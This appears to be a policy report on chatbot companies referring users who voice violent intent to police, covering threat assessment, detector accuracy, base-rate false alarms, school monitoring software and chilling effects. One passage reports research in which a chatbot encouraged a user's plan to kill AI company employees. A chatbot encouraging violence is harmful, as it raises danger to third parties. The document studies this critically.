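In Hicks and Ilgen's survey, 21% of the adults who had thought about shooting someone had told another person. If that share holds nationally, about four million Americans have told someone about such thoughts. Peterson and colleagues counted 79 mass shooters over more than fifty years who had revealed an intention. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap, since most shootings are not mass shootings, but even a much larger number of attackers would be a small fraction of four million.

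Only 35 of the 79 had mentioned a shooting. The other 44 had threatened violence in more general terms, so a company that waited for a specific plan would miss most of the people who give any warning. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a target, means and time. But vague threats are probably also the kind that harmless people type most often.

Peterson and colleagues think that many of these disclosures were cries for help. Shooters who had received counselling had seven times the odds of revealing their plans, and those who had been suicidal before the attack were also more likely to reveal them. In 52 of the 79 cases the shooter told someone in person, and in only ten online. All of these cases predate ChatGPT. Someone who tells a friend may half hope that the friend will stop him, but someone who treats a chatbot as a diary may not. So it is unclear whether attackers confide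 in chatbots as often as in people, or for the same reasons.

### How professionals assess a threat

Threat assessors treat an alarming remark as a reason to start looking into a person. They want to know whether he is moving towards an attack, and they rely more on what he has said and done than on whether he fits a profile. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues drew up a widely used list of eight warning behaviours. The list includes leakage, direct threats to the victim and identification with earlier attackers, according to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*. It also includes "last resort" language, which suggests that the person sees violence as the only option left. The Lee County woman's "last chance" could be an example.

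Some of what assessors look for is easy to find in a chat log, but most of it needs checking elsewhere.

| Sign | What a chat can show | What needs outside facts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific plan | A method, place or date, and whether the details become more exact | Whether the user has done anything to carry it out |
| Named target | A name and the reason for the grievance | Whether the person exists and has received threats |
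| Access to weapons | A claim to own or have bought one | Purchase records, relatives' accounts or a search |
| Approach behaviour, such as following the target | The user's own description of it | The target's account, camera footage or phone records |
| Recent loss | A break-up, dismissal or bereavement, often at length | Whether it happened and who is supporting the user |
| Past violence | Whatever the user admits | Police, court and medical records |

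The researchers who followed the hospital patients asked them how recent and frequent their violent thoughts were, whether the imagined harm was getting more serious, and whether they had been near the person they thought about hurting. Chat logs have one advantage over such interviews, in which patients may misremember or lie: they are dated and record what the user wrote with no clinician present. If someone has written about the same colleague every night for a month, a reviewer can see that more easily than a psychiatrist could in an hour's interview.

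Psychiatrists can ask questions, but even they have made serious mistakes. Gellerman and Suddath describe two men who spoke of violent fantasies, and the men's words don't make it obvious which of them would kill. Staff at one American hospital concluded that Carl Carson, a patient, talked about his aggressive fantasies to shock people. Two days after they discharged him, he shot and killed a security guard. In Georgia, a police officer named Gordon Garner told a psychologist that he had vividly imagined killing his captain and several others. Two weeks later, the psychologist told Garner's superiors, who demoted and eventually dismissed him. Garner said he had never meant to hurt anyone, and a jury awarded him damages.

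Reviewers at a chatbot company never meet the user but can ask the police to, which is a reasonable argument for referring doubtful cases. But the police visit then becomes part of the assessment, so everyone who needs assessing has to go through one.

### Why chats are harder to read than threats made to people

Much of what people write to chatbots looks like a threat if the reader doesn't realize it is role-play. In role-play, the user and the chatbot write a scene together, commonly in the first person and the present tense. A user who writes "I raise the axe" may be describing what a Viking character does. Users often, but not always, put actions between asterisks, and a scene can continue for days after the message that set it up.

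Software also has trouble telling intent from fiction. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors that look for signs of psychological risk in chats. Its classifiers were trained on conversations without role-play. The paper suggests that they may have missed signs of risk in real companion chats because of this gap, while a general language model may have taken stage directions literally.

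Novelists present a similar problem, and people who want dangerous information can pretend to be novelists. A reviewer can ask whether the user wants more technical detail than the story needs. A thriller has to convince readers that a shotgun is frightening, but it rarely needs to explain how the pellets would spread in a room of a given size. A long manuscript used to be decent evidence that someone was writing a book, but it is weaker evidence now because the chatbot can produce forty pages of a fake manuscript in a few minutes.

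Anger can also be mistaken for intent. In a California case that Gellerman and Suddath discuss, a man told an evaluator that if he saw a certain co-worker again, "I would really try to kill him. I need to get over that." The evaluator learned that he had no history of violence and no plan to find the co-worker, and decided that his hostile feelings were normal. A reviewer who saw only the first sentence might have called the police.

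Some users type threats to find out what the chatbot will do. News reports about arrests will probably lead more people to try this, such as teenagers curious about whether Claude really reports people. Their messages may look exactly like real threats because they are trying to be convincing.

The chatbot's replies can also change what a user writes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot told him to try to bring her back first, and said that if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, he should do it "with her beside you". The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, a third of cases in one place and 17%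 in another. It reports that they discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases.

A chatbot's encouragement makes it harder to judge a user's intent from the log. A user who goes along with a chatbot that encourages violence may be less committed than his words suggest, or the chatbot may have talked him into something he would otherwise have dropped. Investigators in the Palm Beach County case, who did not have ChatGPT's replies, could not tell which. On 3 December 2026 a group of American state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to strengthen safeguards against such encouragement, according to the Associated Press's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Better safeguards would make attacks less likely and users' own intentions somewhat easier to see.

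Long chat histories are also hard to review. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues exchanged 391,562 messages with their chatbots, each averaging more than 20,000 messages over about 250 conversations. No reviewer will read all of that before deciding whether to call the police. Someone, or more likely a program, has to choose which passages the reviewer sees, and that choice can determine the decision before the reviewer reads anything.

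### How accurately models and people detect violent intent

The most relevant test so far comes from the digital health company Sword Health. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built a two-stage detector. A small, fast model flags possible risk, and a second model is meant to filter out metaphors, exaggeration and talk of past events. They tested it on 400 conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing the patient, based on real people's posts about mental health. For the cases involving harm to others, they rewrote the posts so that the patient was the one expressing the intent. Five psychologists provided the labels.

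The detector flagged 92% of the conversations that the psychologists had labelled as showing a risk to others, and 7% of the rest. Of the conversations it flagged for harm to others, 84% had that label. But a conversation got the label if even one psychologist saw a risk. When the researchers required a majority instead, that share fell to 55%. The results for self-harm hardly changed.

The psychologists mostly agreed about which patients were suicidal but disagreed much more about which ones might hurt someone else. This is a problem for human review at AI companies, because a company may report far more people if any one reviewer can trigger a referral than if most reviewers must agree, even when the reviewers are equally skilled and read the same chats. The paper favors counting a single psychologist's concern because someone may die if a danger is missed. That makes sense when the chatbot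 responds with a few careful questions, as it did in the paper's system, but it is harder to defend when the response is to send armed police.

The detector was also poor at spotting when risk appeared. It caught only 57% of the individual messages that the psychologists had marked as risky, including those about self-harm. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, it reacted two or more messages late. A short delay hardly matters if the user is planning something for next month, but it could if he is about to act.

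Moore and colleagues worked with real conversations, and their results were less encouraging. They had one of Google's Gemini models label each message, using the three messages before it as context. The model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts towards others. Two of the researchers checked them all and upheld 82, or 61.7%. They upheld 85.2% of the messages marked for suicidal thoughts. The team had already rewritten the instructions several times to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements. Nobody read all the unmarked messages, so we don't know how many violent ones the model missed. The participants were also an unusual group, and a model might do better or worse on ordinary users.

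The rate of false alarms can depend heavily on the choice of model. *AICompanionBench* (Ren et al., 2026) tested how 20 language models classified excerpts from real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. The share of harmless conversations that a model wrongly classified as harmful ranged from 3% to 90%. Some models labelled an obvious role-play as physical aggression. The model with the 3% rate is not necessarily the best one to use, because a model can also raise few false alarms by missing real harm. The models were judging whether a conversation was harmful, which is easier than judging what its user would do next.

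Language models seem to be more consistent than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human raters with three models that followed the same detailed written rules on 392 conversations. When judging intent in the category of non-violent crime, the humans disagreed with one another on about 30% of conversations, and the models on about 8%. The gap was smaller in the other two categories. Consistency helps a company treat users alike, but the three models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

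The researchers also attributed some of the disagreement to human mistakes under the written rules, such as flagging death threats that had no identifiable target. A threat assessor might not consider these mistakes, because many mass shooters made only vague threats. OpenAI might not either, under its revised criteria. Raters' accuracy can only be judged against a rule, and companies have not agreed on one.

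None of these studies followed users to see whether they hurt anyone. The 92% in the Sword Health test measures agreement with psychologists who read the same invented conversations. Because the patients weren't real, nobody could check the psychologists' judgments against what happened later. No published study is known to have compared what chatbot users wrote with what they later did, though OpenAI and the police together have the records to do it.

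Research on self-harm has got further. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read a random sample of 600 real conversations from a collection of 20,000 to look for dangers that every automated check had missed. They didn't know how the software had judged each conversation. The paper put the upper limit for such failures at three in 600, or 0.5% of conversations. It tested whether the system recognised what users had written, and didn't try to predict suicide. A similar audit for threats to others would at least show how many alarming conversations reviewers never see.

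### One message in three conversations

Suppose a user types, "He locks up alone on Thursdays. This week I'll be waiting out back with the shotgun." The message contains a target, a weapon, a place and a time, so it looks like a plan even under a strict definition.

In the first conversation, the user has been working for three weeks on a crime novel set in a seaside town. "He" in the flagged line is a pub landlord who cheated the narrator's brother, and the user next asks for a less melodramatic version of the line. A reviewer should dismiss the flag. She would have reason to look again if the fictional pub had the same name and street as a real one near the user, or if the user asked how long pubs normally keep their camera recordings and never used the answer in the book.

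The second user is a cook who lost his job on Monday. He has spent the evening raging about the manager, who he says kept his last wages. Two messages after the line about the shotgun, he writes that he doesn't own one and asks how to claim the money. He has a grievance, a real target and a recent loss, which would all count as warning signs on a checklist. But he seems to be moving from anger to claiming his wages. The reviewer could reasonably leave him alone and check whether he returns to the subject before Thursday. She can't be sure that he has no gun, though, and someone who gave great weight to the manager's safety might still want a referral.

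The third user is also a cook with a grudge over wages. Over the previous four days he has asked whether the alley behind the restaurant has a camera, and mentioned sitting there in his car on two nights. He says a cousin is lending him a shotgun, and he has asked who would take his dog if he weren't around. Here the company should call the police quickly. This is still only what he says about himself, but officers can talk to the cousin, warn the manager and find out whether anyone has noticed the car.

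A reviewer who saw only the line and the three messages before it, as Moore and colleagues did, could easily confuse the two cooks, because both cooks' earlier messages might be complaints about the manager. The evidence against the third user is spread over several earlier days, and the second user's retraction comes after the flag. A person who opens the file an hour later can read the retraction, which software that reacts the moment a message arrives will always miss. Waiting an hour adds little risk when it is Monday night and the threat is for Thursday.

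## How many reports would be false alarms

Even reviewers who nearly always judge users correctly might report more harmless users than dangerous ones, because harmless users are so much more common. The share of reports that are false alarms depends largely on the base rate, the share of all users who are really planning violence. Nobody has measured that rate for any chatbot.

### Why a rare danger produces mostly false positives

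Call the base rate *b*, the share of dangerous users that the software flags *s*, and the share of harmless users that it flags by mistake *f*. The share of flagged users who are really dangerous is then

(*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction represents the dangerous users the software catches, and the bottom adds the harmless users it flags. When *b* is tiny, almost everyone is harmless, so even a very small *f* can produce far more false flags than true ones.

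In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 900 million users, and one in a million of them, or 900 people, is planning violence. The software flags 90% of those 900 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users is dangerous.

This software is right about 99.9% of users, but that doesn't show it works well. Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999% of them and would still miss all 900.

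The same software's flags would be correct much more often if it were used to detect a more common danger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that came to 1.2 million people a week, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If software with the invented error rates above were used to find them, about 57% of its flags would be correct, because there would be 1,500 times as many people to find for every million users.

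### What human review changes

Suppose reviewers then read every flagged conversation and refer 95% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones to the police. The police would receive reports about roughly 770 dangerous people and 900 harmless ones. Review would make the reports much more accurate, but more than half would still be false alarms. The company would also fail to report about 130 dangerous users, because the software missed 90 and the reviewers dismissed 40.

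Before any screening, there is one dangerous user for about every million harmless ones. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (90% divided by 0.1%), and the reviewers are 950 times as likely to refer a flagged user who is dangerous as one who is harmless. Together, the two steps make a dangerous user 855,000 times as likely to be referred as a harmless one. Because there are about a million harmless users for each dangerous one, slightly more than half of the referrals would still be false alarms.

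These error rates are optimistic. The Sword Health detector wrongly flagged 7% of the conversations in which psychologists saw no risk to others, and 7% of 900 million users would be 63 million people. That test used only conversations about mental health, so the rate would presumably be much lower among people asking about everyday topics such as recipes, but it would have to be 70 times lower to reach 0.1%.

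The example also assumes that the software and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, and they probably don't. The harmless conversations that reach reviewers are the ones that looked most like planned violence, such as the crime novelist's line about the shotgun, and whatever misled the software may well mislead a person too. The problem gets worse if a language model chooses the passages that the reviewer reads. If reviewers referred 1% of the harmless users they saw instead of 0.1%, the police would receive 9,000 false alarms and the same 770 real ones.

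Some overlap between what the software and the reviewers catch could help, since dangerous users who write plainly enough for software to catch them are probably easier for a reviewer to recognise too. But the reviewers in the example dismiss only about 40 dangerous users, so this could add at most about 40 correct reports. If reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as the software about harmless users, that could add thousands of false reports.

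The table changes one part of the invented example at a time.

| Invented case | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 770 | 900 | 46% |
| Reviewers refer 1% of the harmless users they see | 770 | 9,000 | 8% |
| Looser software flags 95% of dangerous users and 1% of the rest | 812 | 9,000 | 8% |
| One user in 100,000 is planning violence | 7,700 | 900 | 90% |
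| One user in 10 million is planning violence | 77 | 900 | 8% |

Neither base rate in the last two rows is absurd, yet nine in ten referrals are correct under one and fewer than one in ten under the other. Critics who say the base rate proves that most referrals are false alarms are therefore claiming more than anyone knows.

In the row on looser software, lowering the threshold means the company would report about 43 more dangerous users and 8,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 190 more harmless users for each additional dangerous one. The average over all the reports in that row is much lower, at about 11 harmless users for each dangerous one. But someone deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the 190, because the company could make most of the correct reports without lowering it.

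Reviewers would also have to read the flagged conversations. At five minutes each, 900,000 conversations would take 75,000 hours. About forty full-time reviewers could read them in a year, but if that many were flagged every week, the company would need about 2,000. The small OpenAI team that Pulitzer Center describes was already unable to keep up. Reviewers who fall behind will skim conversations or leave them unread, so looser flagging criteria could lead to more missed attackers as well as more false alarms.

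### What OpenAI's referral count can show

OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are far fewer than the 1,670 reports in the original example, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is more accurate than the imaginary company. OpenAI may have a higher threshold for referring users, or a smaller share of its users may be dangerous. The example also doesn't specify the period its reports cover.

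Even if every referral to police was a mistake, and each was about a different person, OpenAI would have wrongly reported a little over 200 people in three months, out of about a billion users. That would be bad for those people, but it would not be mass reporting.

The count doesn't show how many of the 200 people OpenAI reported were dangerous. It could be 190, or only ten. The number of missed attackers is just as uncertain. If the invented figure of 900 ChatGPT users planning violence were right, OpenAI would have missed about 700 of them even if every referral was correct. Outsiders usually learn of a missed attacker only after an attack, and then only if someone finds the chats. Tumbler Ridge is the best-known example.

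False alarms are hard to count even with the police's help. If officers visit a man and take away his guns, and he never hurts anyone, he may have been harmless or the visit may have stopped him. An arrest doesn't show that he was dangerous either, because making a threat can be a crime even if he would never have carried it out. The best measure is probably what officers found when they investigated, such as a weapon, a real target, earlier threats to that target, or nothing. To learn about dangerous users its software misses, OpenAI could check how many people later charged with serious violence had accounts that the software had flagged.

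OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing anything like this. Rijo points out that the company hasn't even promised to publish an error rate for the system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. That rate would be much easier to measure, because someone can check a user's age.

### What schools have learned from monitoring software

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. Some districts have recorded how often the software was wrong.

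*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of data from Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring system Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of them were nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their photographs. Gaggle had already deleted the photographs from their Google Drives, so only students with copies elsewhere could show that the alert was wrong.

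If about a third of the alerts were useful, Gaggle did far better than the hypothetical software. But Gaggle looks for several problems, including bullying and self-harm, which are much more common than planned attacks. An alert may also count as useful if it leads to a conversation with a counsellor. If the officials had counted only students who were about to attack someone, almost all of the alerts would probably have been false. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but that figure combines the two.

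In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. Flagging that many students doesn't help staff much in working out who is dangerous. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

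Alerts also create records that can leak. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about the software, they inadvertently gained access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the names left in. Newsday reported that the documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

Some alerts have led to arrests. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle was monitoring the chat, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and then kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological assessment and 20 days at an alternative school.

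Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". The law gave staff little freedom to do that, and his company has an obvious interest in blaming the school. A law requiring chatbot companies to report every threat could cause the same problem, because reviewers can reduce false alarms only if they are free to dismiss flags.

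School monitoring software also led to a Florida arrest that could be mistaken for a chatbot referral. In DeLand, a 13-year-old boy used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. The software, Gaggle, immediately alerted the police officer assigned to the school, according to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025). The boy said he was joking, but police arrested him. Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say* attributes the alert to Gaggle's monitoring of the school's computers, and OpenAI is not known to have made a report.

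Gaggle correctly detected what the boy had typed. Whether the alert was a false positive depends on whether he would have hurt his friend, which his arrest doesn't show. An analyst who used arrests to measure accuracy would count the alert as correct even if he would never have hurt him.

Another of Lurye's cases is closer to a company referral. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story, visible only to people she had chosen. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. Unlike a chatbot user, she had written to other people, who could have been frightened. But those people could also have told the police that she was joking, and someone who types the same joke to Claude has no one who saw it and could do that.

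In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts from Gaggle's software over four years. The alerts led the authorities to use a state law 72 times, or about once for every seven alerts, to have a child examined for mental illness without consent. The published figures don't show how many of those examinations were needed, so the software may have found many children in serious danger, or adults may have overreacted to some of its alerts.

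Gaggle's alerts are more like OpenAI's flags than its referrals to police. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation and report only a few of the users they look at, so homework and jokes should make up a much smaller share of its referrals than of Gaggle's alerts. Schools have the advantage that a teacher knows the child, can ask him the same day what he meant, and may be able to see whether he and his friend are laughing about it.

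### How many child-safety reports police can use

Companies have reported suspected child sexual abuse material for far longer than they have reported chatbot users over violence. Police in some countries have published what they found in the reports of suspected abuse material.

Child sexual abuse material is in some ways easier to detect. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes two methods. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, while a classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI told European regulators that a human moderator checks what the classifiers find before the company reports it.

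In 2020 the Irish police received 4,192 reports from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The police confirmed child sexual abuse material in 852 of them, about 20%, and considered 409 actionable. They classed 471, about 11%, as false positives. The council also found that the police had kept data on people they had cleared.

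Germany's results were better but still poor. Its federal police received 205,728 reports from the center in 2024 and found that about 99,000, or 48%, didn't concern anything criminal under German law.

A report can be correct even if police can't use it. The image may show real abuse, but the report may contain too little information to identify who uploaded it. An image may also be illegal in the United States but legal in the country that receives the report. So the Irish figures don't mean that four out of five people reported were innocent.

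These systems work on a huge scale, and American law encourages companies to report doubtful cases because it punishes knowing failures to report but not mistaken reports made in good faith. OpenAI can be much more selective about violence, so a larger share of its violence referrals will probably be useful. But it has no catalogue of known threats to compare messages with, and it must predict what the user will do, so it could easily lose this advantage if it reported on the same scale.

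### The father whom Google reported

A report can also be wrong when the software has recognised an image correctly. One example is the San Francisco father who photographed his son's groin for a doctor in February 2021. His case became widely known in August 2022, when Kashmir Hill reported it in The New York Times, calling him Mark.

The picture did show a naked child's genitals. The classifier could not detect that a nurse had asked for it, and Google's human reviewer either didn't know or didn't consider the possibility. Google was wrong about why he had taken the picture. A reviewer who reads a violent message also has to judge why it was written, but she often has the rest of the conversation to help her.

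Google shut down Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. He lost his email, contacts and years of family pictures. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. The police investigator who cleared him could not reach him because neither his phone number nor his email worked. OpenAI also bans users and reports some of them to the police. An OpenAI ban is unlikely to cut off someone's phone, but it can leave an innocent user without the conversation that would explain what he meant.

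Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had gone through much the same thing. Google filed more than 600,000 child-abuse reports in 2021, so two cases can't show how often its reports were wrong. Both men had medical records that explained the pictures, but a person who sent a chatbot angry messages may have nothing similar to show the police.

### Whether a false alarm costs only a short visit

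Someone who wants companies to report sooner can accept these figures and still think the reports are worthwhile. If two officers knock on the door, talk to the user for twenty minutes and leave, a false alarm has done very little harm compared with a murder. Similarly, a school counsellor in Vancouver said Gaggle's mistakes gave her a chance to meet students she might not otherwise have met.

The reply works quite well for the original invented example, in which police would visit about 1.2 harmless people for each dangerous one. But a visit won't always prevent an attack. If one in ten visits to dangerous people did, which is another invented figure, the 770 correct reports would prevent 77 attacks, and police would visit about 12 harmless people for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that. With the looser software, police would make about 1,900 needless visits for each additional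 attack prevented.

Even 1,900 short conversations might be justified if they saved someone's life. They are harder to justify if a few of those visits go badly wrong, as other police visits have. Meeting a teenager at the door of a house that officers believe contains a gun is also riskier than meeting one in a counsellor's office.

A short visit is less of a burden on a harmless user, but it is also less likely to stop a dangerous one. A user who is planning a murder can say he was joking. To tell him apart from a user who really was, officers need to look for evidence elsewhere, as the Palm Beach County detectives did.

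### How many reports police can handle

The total number of police hours isn't the main problem. If two officers spent two hours on each of 10,000 reports a year, that would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 full-time officers. A proper investigation might take ten times as long, which would require about 220 officers. American state and local forces have more than 700,000 officers in total.

Some of those officers are in the wrong place or aren't trained for the work. Nearly half of American local police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, and a department that small is unlikely to have its own threat assessment team. Its first chatbot referral may also arrive outside normal working hours and concern a resident nobody there knows.

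Police may find it harder to sort the reports than to visit the people reported. In 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford studied the system for child-safety reports. They found that American police were overwhelmed by the volume and often couldn't tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports could look almost identical when only one would lead to a person who was abusing a child. They estimated that perhaps 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced support for child-safety investigators, so the company evidently sees that reports alone are not enough.

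The FBI, which received several of the known chatbot referrals, has mishandled an important warning before. In January 2018 a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz called its tip line to warn that he had guns and might attack a school. The FBI didn't pass the warning to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people in Parkland. The tip line was then receiving about 1.5 million calls and online messages a year. A few hundred referrals from OpenAI would add little to that total, but they wouldn't be much use if staff handled them as they did the warning about Cruz.

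Through Britain's Prevent programme, teachers, doctors and others can refer people they think may be drawn into terrorism. In the year to March 2024 the programme received 6,922 referrals and accepted 512 people, about 7%, for specialist support. The people making these referrals have often met the person they refer, which chatbot reviewers never have.

A school first referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent in 2019, when he was 13, after he had looked up school shootings on a school computer. Two more referrals followed in 2021. Officials closed the case each time, and in July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. A later review found that officials had closed the case too soon and had put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology. A lower reporting threshold would not have helped, because he had already been referred three times.

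Police could sort chatbot referrals more easily if reviewers separated what they knew from what they were guessing. A useful referral would include the messages, the time of the latest threat, any sign that the user was joking, and whether the reviewers had disagreed. Officers could then prioritize a user who says he has borrowed a shotgun over one who has asked how to claim his wages.

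## Whether fear of being reported changes what people write

The possibility of a police visit may affect everyone who uses a chatbot, not only the people the company reports. A chilling effect occurs when lawful users become more careful about what they type because they fear that someone is reading it or may punish them.

In a report on AI policy after Tumbler Ridge for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, Hannaford (2026) warns that giving the state more access to chatbot conversations would lead to "ongoing self-censorship". He thinks people use chatbots to test ideas and explore doubts, and will do so less if they have to think twice before asking a question.

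Fear of being reported might lead a novelist to drop a murder scene, or stop a woman in a state that bans abortion from asking about pills. For public safety, the most worrying case is a man who is thinking about killing his boss and stops telling ChatGPT about it, because then the chatbot can't calm him down and OpenAI can't warn anyone. He may also switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors. There is decent research on whether surveillance puts people off reading about sensitive subjects, but very little on whether it stops them confiding violent thoughts.

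### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, including a programme that collected data from Google and other internet companies. Researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the news.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends data from eleven countries on 282 search terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. Searches for some of the sensitive terms fell by about 5%. One news report on the study claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. The data ended in December 2013, so the study couldn't show whether the change lasted, and some people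 may have moved to another search engine.

Penney's *Chilling Effects*, a 2016 law journal article, covers a longer period. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views were almost a fifth lower after the disclosures than before.

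Penney then fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. Views dropped immediately by over 30%. But views of the article on Hamas had spiked enormously during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014, and without that article the drop was just under 25%. The evidence for a lasting effect also depends heavily on whether the article is included, because views of the whole group kept rising slowly after the drop with it, but fell by about 26,000 a month without it.

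Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% in June 2013. Penney subtracts this and attributes the remaining fall of about 10% to fear of surveillance. His equation has no term for the time of year, so some of that fall could be due to the summer break, which starts in June at many schools and universities and leaves fewer students writing essays about terrorism.

He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint, which fits a modest effect better than a large one.

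Other studies found smaller or shorter-lived effects. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides who the user is, and found that people's new privacy habits "faded quickly", as Penney reports. In an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, the risk of embarrassing exposure online did little to change people's behaviour, though the participants may already have been unusually conformist.

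In an experiment published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of about 250 participants that the government might be monitoring them online, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. The reminder mainly discouraged people from commenting when they thought most others disagreed with them, and the effect was clearest among those who considered the surveillance justified. This casts some doubt on the idea that people with nothing to hide will carry on as normal.

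None of these people was confiding in anyone. A reader can easily skip a Wikipedia article, but someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about his marriage may badly want to continue. He also has more to lose, because his messages reveal much more about him than a page view does. The effect on chatbot users could therefore be smaller or larger than the one Penney found, and his percentages shouldn't be used to predict it.

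### What people tell chatbots now

Users can only fear being reported if they know it can happen. DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a June 2026 poll of 1,944 American adults, suggests that many don't. It listed six facts about how companies handle chats, including that employees can review them and that courts and police can subpoena them. Only 25% knew about subpoenas, and 43% knew none of the six. Of the respondents who use AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and offers its own chatbot service, so it benefits from alarming results, though the low level of knowledge is believable.

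Another survey, Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, found that about 40% of AI users suspected companies might save or review their conversations. Almost two-thirds said they would not use AI less because of privacy concerns, although some might be more careful. The more careful users are the relevant group here, but the survey figure doesn't show what they leave out.

The written answers in Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) give a better idea of what people might stop telling chatbots if they feared being reported. Asked what they tell AI but not other people, one person mentioned questions that would make others "take me seriously and think I’m dangerous". Another, who has bipolar disorder, tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from a therapist for fear of forced hospital treatment. This person might start hiding them from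 the chatbot too, because few users will know that OpenAI has treated self-harm differently from threats to others.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried about surveillance and prosecution. Yet they also described sharing more than they would with other tools, partly because the chatbot kept asking follow-up questions. The paper finds no evidence that ChatGPT and similar chatbots carry out "proactive surveillance". They may not do so for reproductive health, but OpenAI does look for users who are planning violence.

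*Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot, also found that they gave away more personal information than they needed to. They removed some of it when an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards. People may become more cautious when they reread what they wrote, but few users do this before sending a message.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, come closest to measuring what would make people more or less open. They asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly how various privacy controls would change their willingness to use them this way. Being able to delete conversations or the whole account helped most, but participants often doubted that deletion would work. They weren't asked about the police.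 Deletion also gives little protection against a referral, since a reviewer may have read the message before the user deletes it.

No known published study has tested whether telling users about referrals changes what they type. OpenAI could learn a good deal from its own records. For example, after the Lee County arrest, it could have compared violent messages from Florida with those from states where the case got less coverage. A fall in Florida would still be hard to interpret, because it might mean that frightened people had stopped writing such messages, that fewer teenagers were making jokes, or that people planning attacks had learned to be careful.

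### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

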